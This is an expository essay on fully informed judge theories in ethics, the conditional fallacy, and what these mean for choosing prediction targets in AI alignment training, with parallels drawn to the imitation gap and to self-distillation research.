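# The Conditional Fallacy and Fully Informed Judges as Prediction Targets

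## What a fully informed judge is and why a model might be told to predict one

A fully informed judge is a hypothetical person who knows everything relevant to a question, reasons about it without error, and gives a verdict on it. Moral philosophers use this figure to explain what makes an act right, or what makes something good for a particular person. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people want, propose using the same idea in training. They would have a model predict what people would say if they knew more and thought longer, and treat that prediction as the answer. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether such a judge could exist and how much weight her verdicts would deserve, and the same questions apply to the training proposal.

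People's actual wants are a poor guide to what is good for them. In a LessWrong post, Luke Muehlhauser and a pseudonymous co-author, crazy88, give the example of someone who wants to drink a glass of bleach because they think it is water. If a person's good were simply whatever that person wants, drinking the bleach would be good for them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes the opposite case, someone who has no desire to eat pineapple but would love the taste. The lack of desire doesn't show that eating the pineapple would do them no good.

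A person's quick rating of an option can mislead when they lack a relevant fact. Suppose a household robot can either pass a thirsty person a nearby glass, which they don't know contains bleach, or fetch a fresh one from the kitchen. The person rates the first option higher because the glass is nearer, so a model that predicted such ratings perfectly would recommend the bleach. The obvious fix is to ask what the person would want if they knew what was in the glass. Philosophers who built theories on this fix extended it from that one fact to every fact the person is missing.

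### From Firth's observer to Railton's formula

Roderick Firth gave the best-known version for moral rightness in 1952. As Ben-Moshe reports in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Firth held that to call something right means that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. The observer is omniscient about the non-ethical facts and "omnipercipient", which means, roughly, able to take those facts in vividly. Firth thought any plausible account of her would be "a partial description of God". Without the restriction to non-ethical facts, the observer would already know which acts were right, and the definition would be circular.

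Ideal observer theory holds that an act is right if and only if an ideal observer would approve of it (Kawall 2006, *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*). Its defenders disagree about how much the observer must know. Some require only full information about the case in hand, and many require omniscience. Adam Smith's "impartial spectator", which Ben-Moshe wants to revive, is an earlier and more modest version of the idea. The spectator is a well-informed bystander with no stake in the matter, whom people imagine by drawing on their experience of judging others and being judged by them.

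A second family of theories, the full-information accounts, concerns what is good for one person, and here the judge is an improved version of that same person. In *Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, Sidgwick arrives at the definition that a man's good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw all the consequences of every course open to him and realised them adequately in imagination. He first rejects two simpler definitions. One is Hobbes's, that a man's good is whatever he desires. Sidgwick objects that people want champagne that is sure to disagree with them, because they foresee the bad effects without feeling them in advance. The other is that the good is whatever a person pursues without later regret. He rejects this because some conduct changes people's desires for the worse, so that they never regret it and live out "the life of a contented pig".

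Later writers cite this definition as the founding statement of the view, but Sidgwick preferred another, on which a person's good is what that person would desire if their desires were in harmony with reason. He allowed that this one was intelligible and that it involved only facts, actual or hypothetical, and no judgment of value. But he found it "somewhat paradoxical" that people should commonly mean anything so elaborate by their good on the whole.

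Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) replaces the single act of foresight with a process Brandt called "cognitive psychotherapy". Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that it has little to do with any actual school of therapy. The person confronts a desire with the relevant information, repeatedly, vividly and at the right moment. The process may use only facts and logic. Brandt excludes the prestige of a therapist, evaluative language, reward and punishment, and induced relaxation, since any of these could introduce values. A desire is rational if it would survive this process or arise from it, and irrational if it could not survive. Brandt then proposes replacing talk of what is good with talk of what people rationally desire.

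Some desires take hold so early and so firmly that no amount of information shifts them, and by Brandt's definition those desires are rational. Brandt accepted this awkward consequence, but Sennett rejects it, citing the compulsive eater who fully knows the danger and the alcoholic who goes on drinking after losing family, job and friends. Sennett's objection also applies beyond Brandt's theory, because correcting people's information corrects only those desires that respond to information.

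Peter Railton's formula is probably the one later writers quote most. It comes from *Facts and values* (1986, reprinted in 2003), which is about non-moral goodness, the kind at issue when people ask what someone's good consists in. Shemmer's *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (2011) quotes the formula in full.

In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) writes that a person's good is "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue". He calls the actual person A and the improved one A+. "Want" appears twice because A+ is asked what he would want A to want, were A+ to find himself in A's actual condition, and not what he wants for himself. The phrase "were he to contemplate his present situation" refers to A's situation, with A's body, tastes and circumstances. A+ considers it "from a standpoint fully and vividly informed". "Fully" covers the laws of nature as well as the particular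 facts about A. "Vividly" is meant to meet Sidgwick's worry about the champagne, that a person can know a fact and still give it too little weight. A+ is also free of "cognitive error or lapses of instrumental rationality", so he makes no mistakes in thinking or in fitting means to ends.

Railton sets no test for the ends themselves, so A+ need not be benevolent. Shemmer explains why it is hard to add that requirement. To be benevolent towards people is to intend to promote their well-being, so a definition of well-being that required a benevolent judge would be circular.

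Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveler who feels wretched in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, which people often can't detect by introspection, and milk would make it worse. Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed counterpart, knows this. He also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find clear liquids and what would happen if Lonnie stayed dehydrated. Given all this, Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear liquids, so they are good for Lonnie regardless of what he craves.

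### The schema and its counterfactual

Firth's and Railton's definitions have the same shape. For any claim p of the relevant kind:

> p is true if and only if, were there a fully informed judge J, J would judge that p.

In Firth's case, p is "this act is right", J is any ideal observer, and J judges that p by approving of the act. In Railton's case, p is "clear liquids are good for Lonnie", J is Lonnie-Plus, and J judges that p by wanting Lonnie to want clear liquids.

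The right-hand side is a counterfactual, a statement about what would be the case if something that is not so were so. On the standard account, due to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "if A had been so, C would have been so" is true when C holds in those possible worlds (complete ways things could have been) where A holds that are otherwise most like the actual one. For example, "if she had known what was in the glass, she would have put it down" is true if she puts the glass down in the worlds where she knows what is in it and nothing else differs except what has to change with her knowledge. In those worlds she is still thirsty, she still wants to stay alive, and the rest of the room is the same. Worlds in which she also wants to die do not count, because they are less like the actual one.

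On this account, the comparison needs at least one possible world in which the judge exists, and there may be several closest worlds. If she approves in some of them and disapproves in others, then on Lewis's version it is false that she would approve and also false that she would disapprove. Neither point causes trouble in the bleach example, where only one belief changes. Giving somebody every relevant fact is a much larger change, so there is less reason to assume that such worlds exist or that she gives the same verdict in all the closest ones.

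### Does her verdict make the claim true?

An "if and only if" statement leaves open which side explains the other. A referee's final whistle ends the match, whereas a good doctor's diagnosis of measles identifies a disease the patient already had. The judge's verdict could likewise make something true or report what was already true.

Kawall takes ideal observer theory to say that acts are right because the observer would approve of them. Her approval does not just detect rightness that was already there. Sobel draws the same distinction about a person's good. On the theories Sobel defends, the right sort of desire "grounds, not merely tracks" the truth about what is good for someone. If a judge only tracks the truth, her verdict is strong evidence of something that would be true without her.

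Railton's view is harder to classify than textbooks suggest. Sobel lists him among those who endorsed or developed the view that the informed person's preferences determine value. But Railton writes that facts about Lonnie's constitution and circumstances make the claim about Lonnie's interest true, and that the wants of Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed counterpart, do not. In Railton's comparison, an ideally informed person would give a certain rate of decay in a uranium sample a probability of one fifth because the physics makes it one fifth, and that person's opinion has no effect on the uranium. Railton still uses Lonnie-Plus to pick out which facts about Lonnie count.

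How serious an objection is depends on which reading is chosen. If the judge's verdict makes the claim true, then there is no truth where the judge has no verdict, and any defect in the description of the judge is a defect in the definition. If the verdict is only evidence, the same defect weakens the evidence, and other evidence may make up for it. Muehlhauser and crazy88 apply this to AI, arguing that a definition of value has to give an unambiguous and plausible answer in every case, whereas an AI's technique for finding out what people value only has to be reasonably accurate.

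### Why ask a model for her verdict

Developers commonly train AI systems on human ratings. People compare or score a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers that would score well. The raters are often in a hurry, and they miss things. For a case x, one can write the rating as

$$r(x) = v(x) + b(x) + \varepsilon$$

where v(x) is the verdict the raters would reach if informed and reflective, b(x) is the error they share, and ε is the error peculiar to one rater on one day. Collecting more ratings averages ε away and leaves b(x) untouched. If every rater believes the glass holds water, a thousand of them will agree on the bleach. A model that fits the ratings well has therefore fitted the shared error too. Making v(x) the prediction target, the quantity against which one would measure the model's errors, is an attempt to leave b(x) out. But to write v(x) at all is to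 assume that there is one definite quantity there.

*Abstract approval-direction*, an Arbital piece by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, bases an entire agent design on such a quantity. The agent picks the action a that maximizes V(a), defined as how good the human operator would consider a to be "upon reflection". Christiano contrasts this with writing down a utility function, which scores outcomes, and building an agent to maximize it. He says that a formal definition of V needs formal definitions of "the operator" and "upon reflection". The second is the idealization procedure, the steps that turn an actual person into the judge, and until it is defined there is no definite V to compute.

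Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar point about chess in a comment under crazy88's post. Telling a programmer that the machine should make good moves, meaning wise and well-informed ones, doesn't help. The programmer can use a rule that identifies a winning position, because search can then approximate the best move even when it can't be computed exactly. Yudkowsky thought informed judgment might be handled the same way. The AI would accurately model how a person decides, separate what the person ultimately wants from what the person believes, replace those beliefs with its own better ones, and run the decision again, so that the bleach drinker gets water. He added that an accurate model of human decisions would be very messy, and that swapping in better beliefs might not be enough to produce coherent advice.

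The bleach case is easy because the want was fine and only a belief was wrong. Zhuang (2025) gives a harder case in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*. David, another miserable traveler, wants to switch on the radio, which has only boring news, and does not know that there is a music festival near his apartment. Whether a fully informed David would want him to go depends on whether music is something David would value for its own sake, and a complete description of the festival does not settle that. Zhuang argues that Railton faces a problem however the informed David's wants are determined. If observers cannot tell what he would want, the account threatens to become circular. If they can tell from David's present desires, his good is no longer independent of his state of mind. If they can tell only from what he would become, it is unclear why the actual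 David should care. The first worry is the weakest objection to Railton, who can say that David's interest exists whether or not anyone can detect it, but that reply does not help anyone who has to predict what the informed David would want.

### Four questions about the target

"Is the target well-defined?" bundles together four questions, and a yes to one does not bring a yes to the others.

1. **Could the judge exist?** The schema describes her by what she knows and how she reasons. Those requirements might conflict with one another, or with her being a person at all.
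2. **Is her verdict unique?** It has to come out the same on every acceptable way of specifying her. Railton raised this doubt in a footnote and sketched two tentative answers, each resting on what he himself calls a big if. Small changes in belief have fairly definite effects on desire, so a long series of them might lead all the way to A+, if the order in which A learns things makes no difference in the end. And because people's desires tend to vary with their beliefs, the desires of A+ may be largely fixed as well, if the description of A+ settles everything he believes.
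3. **Does it answer the question we face?** A+ presumably wants no more information for himself, since he has it all, while A may need some badly. Railton warned that giving people the information could disturb the very psychology one hoped to measure.
4. **Can anyone learn it from data?** Kawall thinks ordinary cases are manageable. We can predict how a bat will react without having echolocation ourselves, and we can be confident that an ideal observer would react badly to torture. But people can watch bats and correct their predictions. There are no recorded verdicts from an ideal observer.

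Critics who raise the conditional fallacy argue that a fully informed judge is a misleading guide to imperfect people, because making someone ideal can change the facts in question. Defenders of what Shemmer calls the advice model reply that the judge should tell us what she wants for us as we actually are. Sobel and Connie Rosati argue that no one person could be fully informed, since she would have to occupy conflicting points of view at once. Others think a specified procedure is enough, without a perfect judge. One example is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI act on what people would want if they knew more and thought longer, where those wishes agree. David Enoch asks why anyone should idealize unless there is already a truth to find, and those who share his suspicion think the judge has no authority of her own. Logicians disagree about whether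 statements about an impossible judge are all trivially true or can be informative. People also disagree about whether better informed judges would converge or keep disagreeing however much they learned. Some hope that a model trained on human judgments will learn to predict the informed verdict, while others expect it to learn the habits of the people who supplied the data.

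## The objection that such a judge misleads about people who are not ideal

A thirsty person who takes a glass of bleach for water has an excellent reason to find out what is in it. Asking what they would want if fully informed misses that reason, because they would then already know what was in the glass and would put it down without investigating. Hyun (2015), in *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy*, discusses a very similar case, in which a Mr. Thirsty wants gin and is holding a glass of petrol that he takes for gin. He has a reason to ask what is in the glass, but after a full conversation with a well-informed adviser he knows the answer and no longer wants to ask.

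Philosophers call the mistake behind such cases the conditional fallacy. A theory commits it by defining a fact in terms of what would happen under some condition, when meeting that condition would change the fact or its relevance. Robert Shope named the fallacy in his 1978 article *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy* and found it in many areas of philosophy. Southwood, in *Contractualism for Us As We Are*, cites Shope's article for the charge that ideal observer theory commits it.

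### Two ways for a test to go wrong

The clearest examples have nothing to do with value. Suppose we define a live wire as one from which current would flow to any conductor that touched it. C. B. Martin imagined connecting a dead wire to a machine, the electro-fink, that detects contact with a conductor and instantly makes the wire live for as long as the contact lasts. Current would flow on contact, so the definition counts the dead wire as live. Mark Johnston's example shows the opposite error, in which a definition excludes something it should include. A green chameleon sits in the dark, so shy that it blushes red as soon as anyone sees it. If being green means that a thing would look green to a normal observer in good light, this chameleon is not green even when nobody is there. In both cases, as Girard and Moretti explain in *Antirealism and the conditional fallacy*, carrying out the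 test would change the property that the test should reveal.

The blog post *dispositions and counterfactual* (2006) applies the same pattern to ideal people. Your idealized self would correctly believe "I am ideal", but it doesn't follow that you ought to believe it.

A test can also leave the fact it is testing for unchanged but interfere with the response that is supposed to reveal it. Hyun uses such a case against Kate Manne's theory that people have a reason to do something only if they would end up motivated to do it after an ideal adviser had reasoned with them. Whenever Mrs. Prideful deals with someone far more rational than she is, she falls into a deep depression and stops caring about the things she ordinarily cares about. No such people exist, so she leads a normal life. One day she is hungry and has a reason to eat a snack. If she met the adviser, she would still be hungry but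 would want nothing, so Manne's theory implies that she has no reason to eat.

A character this odd can refute a strict definition, but she is no great worry to anyone choosing a training target. More ordinary cases matter more to them, where idealization removes a limitation that a person really has. Southwood illustrates this with G. E. Moore's definition of ability, on which you are able to do something if and only if you would succeed if you chose to. Susan Wolf describes a person attacked on a dark street who is too paralyzed by fear even to consider screaming. She would have screamed if she had chosen to, so the definition counts her as able to scream. But to imagine her making that choice, we have to imagine her without the terror that prevents her from screaming. Defining what people ought to do by first imagining them fully informed and fully rational removes far more than one person's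 fear.

### A filmgoer, a squash player and a surprise party

Suppose someone wants to see a film tonight and doesn't know when it starts. They should look up the session times. A fully informed version of them would already know the times and would leave the house at the right moment without checking. On a theory on which people have reason to do only what their fully informed selves would be motivated to do, the filmgoer has no reason to check.

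The problem does not depend on the details of the example. Robertson (2003), in *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy*, uses the example of a trip to the library and observes that a fully informed and fully rational person cannot be motivated to gather any information. The theory therefore goes wrong about any inquiry, whether the person is checking a bus timetable or getting a second medical opinion. It goes wrong about training for the same reason. Sušnik (2017), in *Ideal Self In Non-Ideal Circumstances*, retells a case from the literature in which a man who keeps making logical mistakes gets the chance to take a logic course. His perfectly rational self makes no mistakes, so it has no wish to enrol.

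Gary Watson's squash player, from a 1975 paper, has a different problem. He has just lost a match and is so angry that he wants to hit his opponent with his racket. A calm and rational version of him would walk over and shake her hand. If the actual player walks over, he will hit her, so he should leave the court and cool down. The idealization misleads by removing his anger, which was the whole reason to keep him away from her, rather than by giving him information he lacked. Going to shake her hand is a courtesy for the calm player but would lead to an assault by the angry one. As Suikkanen puts it in *Contractualism and the conditional fallacy*, considering the act in the hypothetical situation changes its nature, and its consequences there become irrelevant to whether it is good in the actual one. In Michael Smith's well-known remedy, the advice model, the calm player advises the angry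 one instead of setting him an example.

In *Slaves of the Passions* (2007), Mark Schroeder describes Nate, who loves successful surprise parties and can't stand unsuccessful ones. Nate's friends are waiting to surprise him in the living room, and he suspects nothing, so he has a reason to go in. A fully informed Nate would know about the party, so there would be no surprise and nothing in the room that he wanted. The filmgoer can notice that he doesn't know the session times and act on that, but Nate can't act on his reason, because he would no longer have it once he learned of it.

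Robertson reports Sobel's names for these kinds of reasons. A fragile reason is one that the actual person has and the idealized person lacks. A superfragile reason is one that nobody can have and be motivated by at the same time. Sobel's tentative example of a superfragile reason involves a food with a "singular taste", which people are glad to have tried once and never want again. Robertson doubts that the example works, since someone who knows that a food is like that, and that they have never tried it, can try it for that reason. Nate fits Sobel's description better. He will enjoy a party only if nobody tells him about it, so he loses his reason to go once he is told.

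The three cases fail for different reasons, so a single fix is unlikely to cover them. The filmgoer's judge is fully informed, so she has nothing to look up. The squash player's judge has the self-control that the player lacks. In Nate's case, the information spoils the good thing itself. All three are less of a problem for someone who treats the judge's verdict as evidence for a claim than for someone who thinks the verdict makes the claim true. If we go by what the judge would do herself, we will predictably undervalue finding things out, practising, taking precautions against our own weaknesses, and pleasures that depend on not knowing. Someone who treats her verdicts as evidence can discount them on those subjects and trust them elsewhere, but someone who thinks they make claims true has no independent standard for discounting them.

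### Telling the judge less

If full information causes the trouble, one response is to give the judge less of it. Robertson asks in a footnote why an ideal adviser has to know everything. To see that someone should go to the library, the adviser may only need to know that the person is ignorant of something, and could be ignorant of it too.

Hyun reports that Manne makes a similar move with the length of the conversation. By the end of a full conversation with the adviser, Mr. Thirsty knows about the petrol. In a shorter one, the adviser mentions that the glass doesn't hold what he thinks and asks whether he would like to know what it does hold, and Mr. Thirsty says yes. He is then motivated to inquire, which is the right result. Hyun accepts this as a plausible answer to the petrol case, but uses the example of Ms. Introvert to show its limits. She gets lonely if she goes too long without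 talking to anyone, but every conversation exhausts her for weeks. She is lonely now, an old school friend is in town, and she should call. Any conversation with an adviser, however short, would use up her appetite for company, so she would no longer want to call.

The Ms. Introvert example is less far-fetched than it sounds, because an idealization procedure takes a person's time and attention and may change their mood, their friendships or what they are used to. Someone who spent five years studying whether to have children would be better informed at the end, but also five years older. If their answer had changed, we would have to work out how much of the change came from the arguments.

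Stopping early also means that whoever runs the procedure must decide when to stop. After one sentence Mr. Thirsty wants to inquire, but after three he has lost interest. To choose the one-sentence version, we already need to know that he ought to inquire. A general rule might settle such matters in advance. But a rule that the judge should learn that a person is ignorant, and not the facts they lack, would fail in the bleach case, where the judge was useful because she knew what was in the glass.

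Bernard Williams, whose theory of reasons Sušnik defends, thought that such problems could in principle always arise unless the improved person was identical to the actual one. That seems right, and it leaves a trade-off, because a judge identical to us makes our mistakes, while a greatly improved judge is no longer in our situation. Sušnik quotes R. M. Hare's version of the puzzle, which asks about stepping into someone's shoes: "Are the likes and dislikes part of the shoes or not?" The same question applies to the squash player's temper and the filmgoer's ignorance.

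### Judges who have to agree with one another

Some theories replace the single judge with a group. Contractualism is the view that morality, or some part of it, depends on an agreement people would reach under specified conditions. In Southwood's version, an act is wrong if and only if we would all agree to live by a common code that forbids it, supposing we deliberated with one another perfectly rationally. Such deliberators exchange information sincerely, stay open to persuasion and examine their own attitudes.

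Suikkanen argues that this theory commits the conditional fallacy about coercion. Perfect deliberators never settle disagreements by force, and they all know it. A rule against coercion would not change their behaviour, and every extra rule makes a code harder to teach and learn. So they would leave the rule out, and the theory would then imply that coercion isn't wrong among us, who use it fairly often.

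Southwood has two answers. First, people who aren't tempted to use force might become tempted later, and a rule could make that less likely. Second, rules express what a community values, so a society in which nobody was likely to torture might still want a rule against it because of what the rule conveys about the status of persons. Both answers are good, and they make Suikkanen's case look weaker.

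Southwood's next example is more damaging to the theory. Asked how to settle conflicts, perfect deliberators would plausibly choose the method they are so good at, which is long, inclusive and flawlessly rational deliberation. The theory then requires the same of us. Often we can't do it, because there isn't time, the people affected are scattered, or we are not rational enough. Trying can be worse than not trying, since a group that begins a long deliberation with only a few minutes available will probably settle nothing, and if it imitates perfect debate badly, the loudest person will get their way. The same worry applies to a model that predicts what a wiser public would agree to, because the predicted agreement may suit that public but work badly among the people who have to live under it.

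### A proof from the judge's own existence

So far the objection rests on cases, which a defender can dispute one at a time. Alvin Plantinga's 1982 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, "How to be an Anti-realist", contains a proof that doesn't rely on intuitions about cases. It argues against anti-realism about truth, the view that a statement is true if and only if ideally rational people would believe it in ideal circumstances for finding out. This view has the same form as the schema for a fully informed judge, but applies to every statement. Brogaard and Salerno (2005), in *Anti-realism, Theism and the Conditional Fallacy*, set out the argument line by line.

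Write J for "there is a fully informed judge" and V(p) for "a fully informed judge judges that p". The box □ means "necessarily", and the box with an arrow is the counterfactual "if it were so that ..., it would be so that ...". The schema becomes:

$$\Box\,\bigl(p \leftrightarrow (J \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} V(p))\bigr)$$

"Necessarily" belongs in the schema because the schema is supposed to state what truth, or rightness, consists in, rather than record a coincidence. We can now substitute J itself for p.

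1. Necessarily, there is a fully informed judge if and only if, were there one, she would judge that there is one.
2. Suppose that there is one. By step 1, if there were one she would judge that there is. There is one, by supposition, so she does judge it. Hence if J, then V(J).
3. Step 2 relied on nothing except step 1, which is a necessary truth. So its conclusion is necessary too: in every possible world that contains a judge, she judges that there is one.
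4. That covers the closest worlds that contain a judge. So if there were a fully informed judge, she would judge that there is one.
5. By step 1, this is enough to make it true that there is one.

But there is no fully informed judge, so the schema can't hold for every p. The schema already implies step 4, so that step doesn't have to rely on the judge being so well informed that she could hardly overlook herself.

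Crispin Wright's later version stops at this point. Plantinga went further and used the principle that whatever is necessary is necessarily necessary to derive that a judge exists in every possible world. He concluded that the sensible anti-realist should believe in God, since no human being exists necessarily or is guaranteed ideal circumstances for inquiry. He did not take this to refute anti-realism. Brogaard and Salerno, like Wright, instead see an instance of the conditional fallacy. Their reading is better for anyone who wants a definition that does not commit them to God's existence. An anti-realist cannot avoid the result by rejecting classical logic, as followers of Michael Dummett do, because Brogaard and Salerno's version of the proof needs only the weaker intuitionistic logic.

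### What the proof refutes

The proof refutes a schema that is meant to hold necessarily, cover every statement and use one judge for all of them. Firth's and Railton's definitions don't cover every statement. Neither has to apply to "There is a fully informed judge", because that is not a claim about which acts are right or what is good for Lonnie.

They are not safe, though, because the proof has a more general form. Girard and Moretti set out two patterns of argument. If the schema holds necessarily, and p would be true were there a judge, then p is true already. If p would be false were there a judge, and a judge is possible, then p is false already. The reason is short. In any world that has a judge, the closest world with a judge is that world itself, so there the schema says simply that p is true if and only if she judges that p. Her verdict therefore always matches the truth in her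 own world, and we then have to read it back into ours. When a judge is possible, the two patterns together come to this:

$$p \leftrightarrow (J \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} p)$$

The schema can be correct only about claims whose truth wouldn't change if the judge came into existence. Whether torture is wrong presumably wouldn't change, and neither would the fact that drinking bleach is bad for people. But if the judge is an informed version of the person in question, the truth of "He ought to check the session times", "he ought to keep away from his opponent" and "Nate has a reason to go into the living room" would change. A schema of this form has to fail for all claims of this kind, not just these three.

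The existence of a fully informed judge would change whether some evaluative claims are true, even if the judge is a separate person. For example, "somebody is wise enough to decide this without further advice" would be true if there were such a judge, so the schema makes it true today. A model that presented the judge's verdicts as truths about our situation would therefore report that somebody is fit to decide, even if nobody is.

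A counterfactual may be the wrong kind of conditional to use. Suikkanen reports Wright's suggestion of what he calls provisional equations, which say that if the test circumstances obtain, then the thing has the property if and only if it gives the response. This avoids the fallacy because it implies nothing about what happens when the circumstances don't obtain. But that also makes it of little use here, since the circumstances never obtain and we want to know about actual people.

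A definition might instead give each claim its own judge, informed about whatever bears on that claim. Brogaard and Salerno think this much more plausible than a single all-purpose judge. It also blocks the proof at step 1, because the judge suited to deciding whether a given judge exists need not be that same judge. Wright replied that the two might coincide in some case, and one such case would be enough to restart the argument. Brogaard and Salerno showed that the argument needs even less, only a claim that follows from the existence of the judge suited to assess it. Their example is "conditions are suitable for evaluating whether some statement is true". If conditions are suitable for evaluating that statement, then they are suitable for evaluating some statement, so it is true. The proof then shows that necessarily there is somebody in a position to evaluate something, when in fact there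 might have been nobody.

Moretti, in *Brogaard and Salerno on antirealism and the conditional fallacy*, argues that the proof presupposes a controversial reading of counterfactuals that anti-realists need not accept. On that reading, any counterfactual with an impossible "if" clause is automatically true. Girard and Moretti, aiming for a more conclusive reply, argue that the proofs are valid only given contestable metaphysical assumptions, which an anti-realist can reject. One such assumption is that the closest worlds with a judge are among the worlds that "necessarily" covers. Step 4 needs it to move from what is true in every possible world to what is true in those closest worlds.

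The reply may well save anti-realism about truth, but it does much less for a theory of what people ought to do. It would be odd to define goodness by a judge's verdict if the definition failed to apply in the worlds where the judge gives that verdict. The judges in the ordinary cases are also possible. There could be a version of the filmgoer who knows the session times and a version of the squash player who has calmed down, yet the schema gives the wrong answer about both of the actual people.

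In *The conditional fallacy*, Dever, Bonevac and Sosa (2006) examine the problem in general, with solubility and knowledge of French among their starting examples. Girard and Moretti cite the article for its overview and assessment of the argument patterns, and draw on its diagnosis that the problem typically arises when putting a thing in the test situation would change its actual dispositions. Girard and Moretti disagree with Brogaard and Salerno about how much logic anti-realists have to accept before the problem affects them, but do not deny that a wire can be attached to an electro-fink.

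Weaker claims also survive the objection. Williams held that a person has a reason to do something only if they could come to be motivated to do it by sound deliberation from the motives they already have. Sobel objected that superfragile reasons are counterexamples, since nobody can have one and be moved by it at the same time. Robertson answers that "P and Q can't both be true" does not contradict "if P, then Q is possible", just as a caterpillar can become a butterfly although nothing is both at once. The objection is therefore much weaker against a theory that uses improved deliberation only to limit what reasons people can have than against one that derives their reasons from what an improved person would want.

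### Students who copy a teacher who sees more

Machine-learning researchers ran into a problem with the same structure in imitation learning, where a student system learns by matching a teacher's actions. The teacher often has information that the student will lack when it is in use. In a simulator, for instance, the teacher can have a complete map of a building while the student has only a camera. The extra information makes teachers easy to build and very good at their tasks, but a teacher with a map never needs to look around a corner, so the student can't learn to do so by copying it.

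Write s for the full state of the world, which the teacher has, and o for the student's more limited observation. A student that matches the teacher's actions as closely as its observations allow ends up with the average of what the teacher does in all the states that the observation leaves open:

$$\pi_{\text{student}}(a \mid o) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid o)\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(a \mid s)$$

Here π is the probability of taking action a. Let a be "look at the map". The teacher doesn't do this in any state, so every term in the sum is zero and the student never does it either. More demonstrations don't help, because they all come from a teacher who doesn't need the map.

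Luca Weihs and colleagues called the resulting loss the imitation gap in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2021), and illustrated it with a task about doors. In the version with four doors, the first is worth 1 point and opens only with a fixed code, which an agent can learn by trial and error. One of the other three is worth 2 points, and the remaining two are poisoned and worth −2 each. The good door changes at random each round. The teacher knows which it is and always opens it, scoring 2 points a round. The student can't tell the three apart, so by copying the teacher it learns to pick one of them at random. Its average score is (2 − 2 − 2)/3, or about −0.67, whereas it would get 1 if it ignored the teacher and learned the code.

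A small change to the task shows the connection with inquiry. Suppose a note on the wall identifies the good door, and reading it deducts 0.1 points from the score. A student that read the note and then opened the good door would score 1.9. The teacher never reads the note, so the student doesn't learn to read it and keeps opening doors at random.

The parallel with the filmgoer is an inference from the shared structure, and Weihs and colleagues do not argue for it. Both the fully informed self and the teacher have no use for an action that the less informed party badly needs, and in both cases the trouble comes from treating the better-informed party's conduct as a model for the other. The cases differ in that the teacher exists and its actions can be recorded. The student's problem also comes from a fact about averages, whereas the philosophical objection concerns what a definition implies.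 Still, the equation shows why a better teacher doesn't solve the problem, since a teacher that knows more will less often demonstrate what to do when one doesn't know.

As a remedy, Weihs and colleagues proposed adjusting moment by moment how far the student trusts the teacher. They train a second copy of the student by imitation alone. Where that copy can't reproduce the teacher's behaviour, they take this as a sign that the teacher is using information the student lacks, and the main student learns from the task's rewards instead. This requires a reward that doesn't come from the teacher. In the door task, the points provide one, but it is hard to say what would provide one for a moral question, where the judge's verdict was supposed to be the standard.

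The loss in the door task comes from acting out the forecast, that is, from opening a door because the teacher probably would. A student asked only to forecast the teacher could answer that each of the three doors has a one-in-three chance, which would be perfectly calibrated. Anyone who combined that forecast with the points on offer would see that they should enter the code. So a model that predicts a fully informed judge's choices could be accurate and useful, provided that nobody treats a prediction of what she would do as advice to do the same. Training that rewards a model for producing the judge's likely answer, in her confident voice, conflates the prediction with the advice.

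Researchers have recently trained language models in nearly that way. In on-policy self-distillation, a single model serves as both teacher and student. The teacher gets a problem together with privileged information, such as a worked solution, while the student gets only the problem. The student writes an answer, and training pushes its probabilities for each next word towards the teacher's. Siyan Zhao and colleagues described such a method in *Self-Distilled Reasoner* in 2026 and reported good results on mathematical reasoning, with far less generated text than standard reinforcement learning needs. The method is attractive because it gives the student detailed guidance on every word without requiring a separate, stronger teacher.

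This kind of training can weaken a model's reasoning by making it express less doubt, as Jeonghye Kim and colleagues reported in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, also from 2026. A model working through a hard problem often writes that it is unsure or should check a step, then goes back and corrects itself. A teacher copy that is given the solution has little need to write such remarks, and a student trained to match it drops them. Kim and colleagues varied how much information the teacher received and found that richer information suppressed expressions of uncertainty more. When training covered a narrow range of tasks, the students improved quickly on those tasks but did worse on unfamiliar problems, where expressing doubt and changing course would have helped. Across three open models of seven or eight billion parameters, they observed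 drops in performance of up to 40%.

These experiments concern mathematics, where the privileged information is a correct solution and anyone can check the final answer, so Kim and colleagues could tell that something had gone wrong. Extending the result to moral or personal advice is again an inference, and nobody in these experiments consulted a fully informed judge. But if a person asks whether to confront a relative about money, the most useful reply might be "find out first whether she knows the account is empty", and a model that had learned to sound like someone who already knew would be less likely to suggest it. Because the question has no answer key, the model's developers would not see a falling score that revealed the problem.

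## The reply that the judge should advise us as we are

A squash player who copies his calm self will hit his opponent. He could instead ask his calm self for advice, since the calm self knows about his temper and can allow for it. Overton (1996), reviewing the article in which Michael Smith defended this idea, puts the argument in everyday terms. A person's better self stays cool in situations that make the person tense, so it would be foolish to follow his example and more sensible to ask him what to do.

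Philosophers call these two ways of using an ideal judge the example model and the advice model. Railton's 1986 account of a person's good was already an advice model, since A+ says what he would want for A. In a footnote, Railton explains that making A ideal may change A's interests, so what A+ wants for himself could be quite different from what is good for A. Smith applied the advice model to reasons for action in the 1990s. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he gives up several of his earlier arguments but still thinks of the improved counterpart as an adviser.

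### Changing whom the verdict is about

Write A* for the fully informed and fully rational version of a person A. The two models, roughly as Southwood states them, are:

> Example model: A ought to do X if and only if, were A to become A*, A* would want A* to do X.
>
> Advice model: A ought to do X if and only if, were A to become A*, A* would want A to do X.

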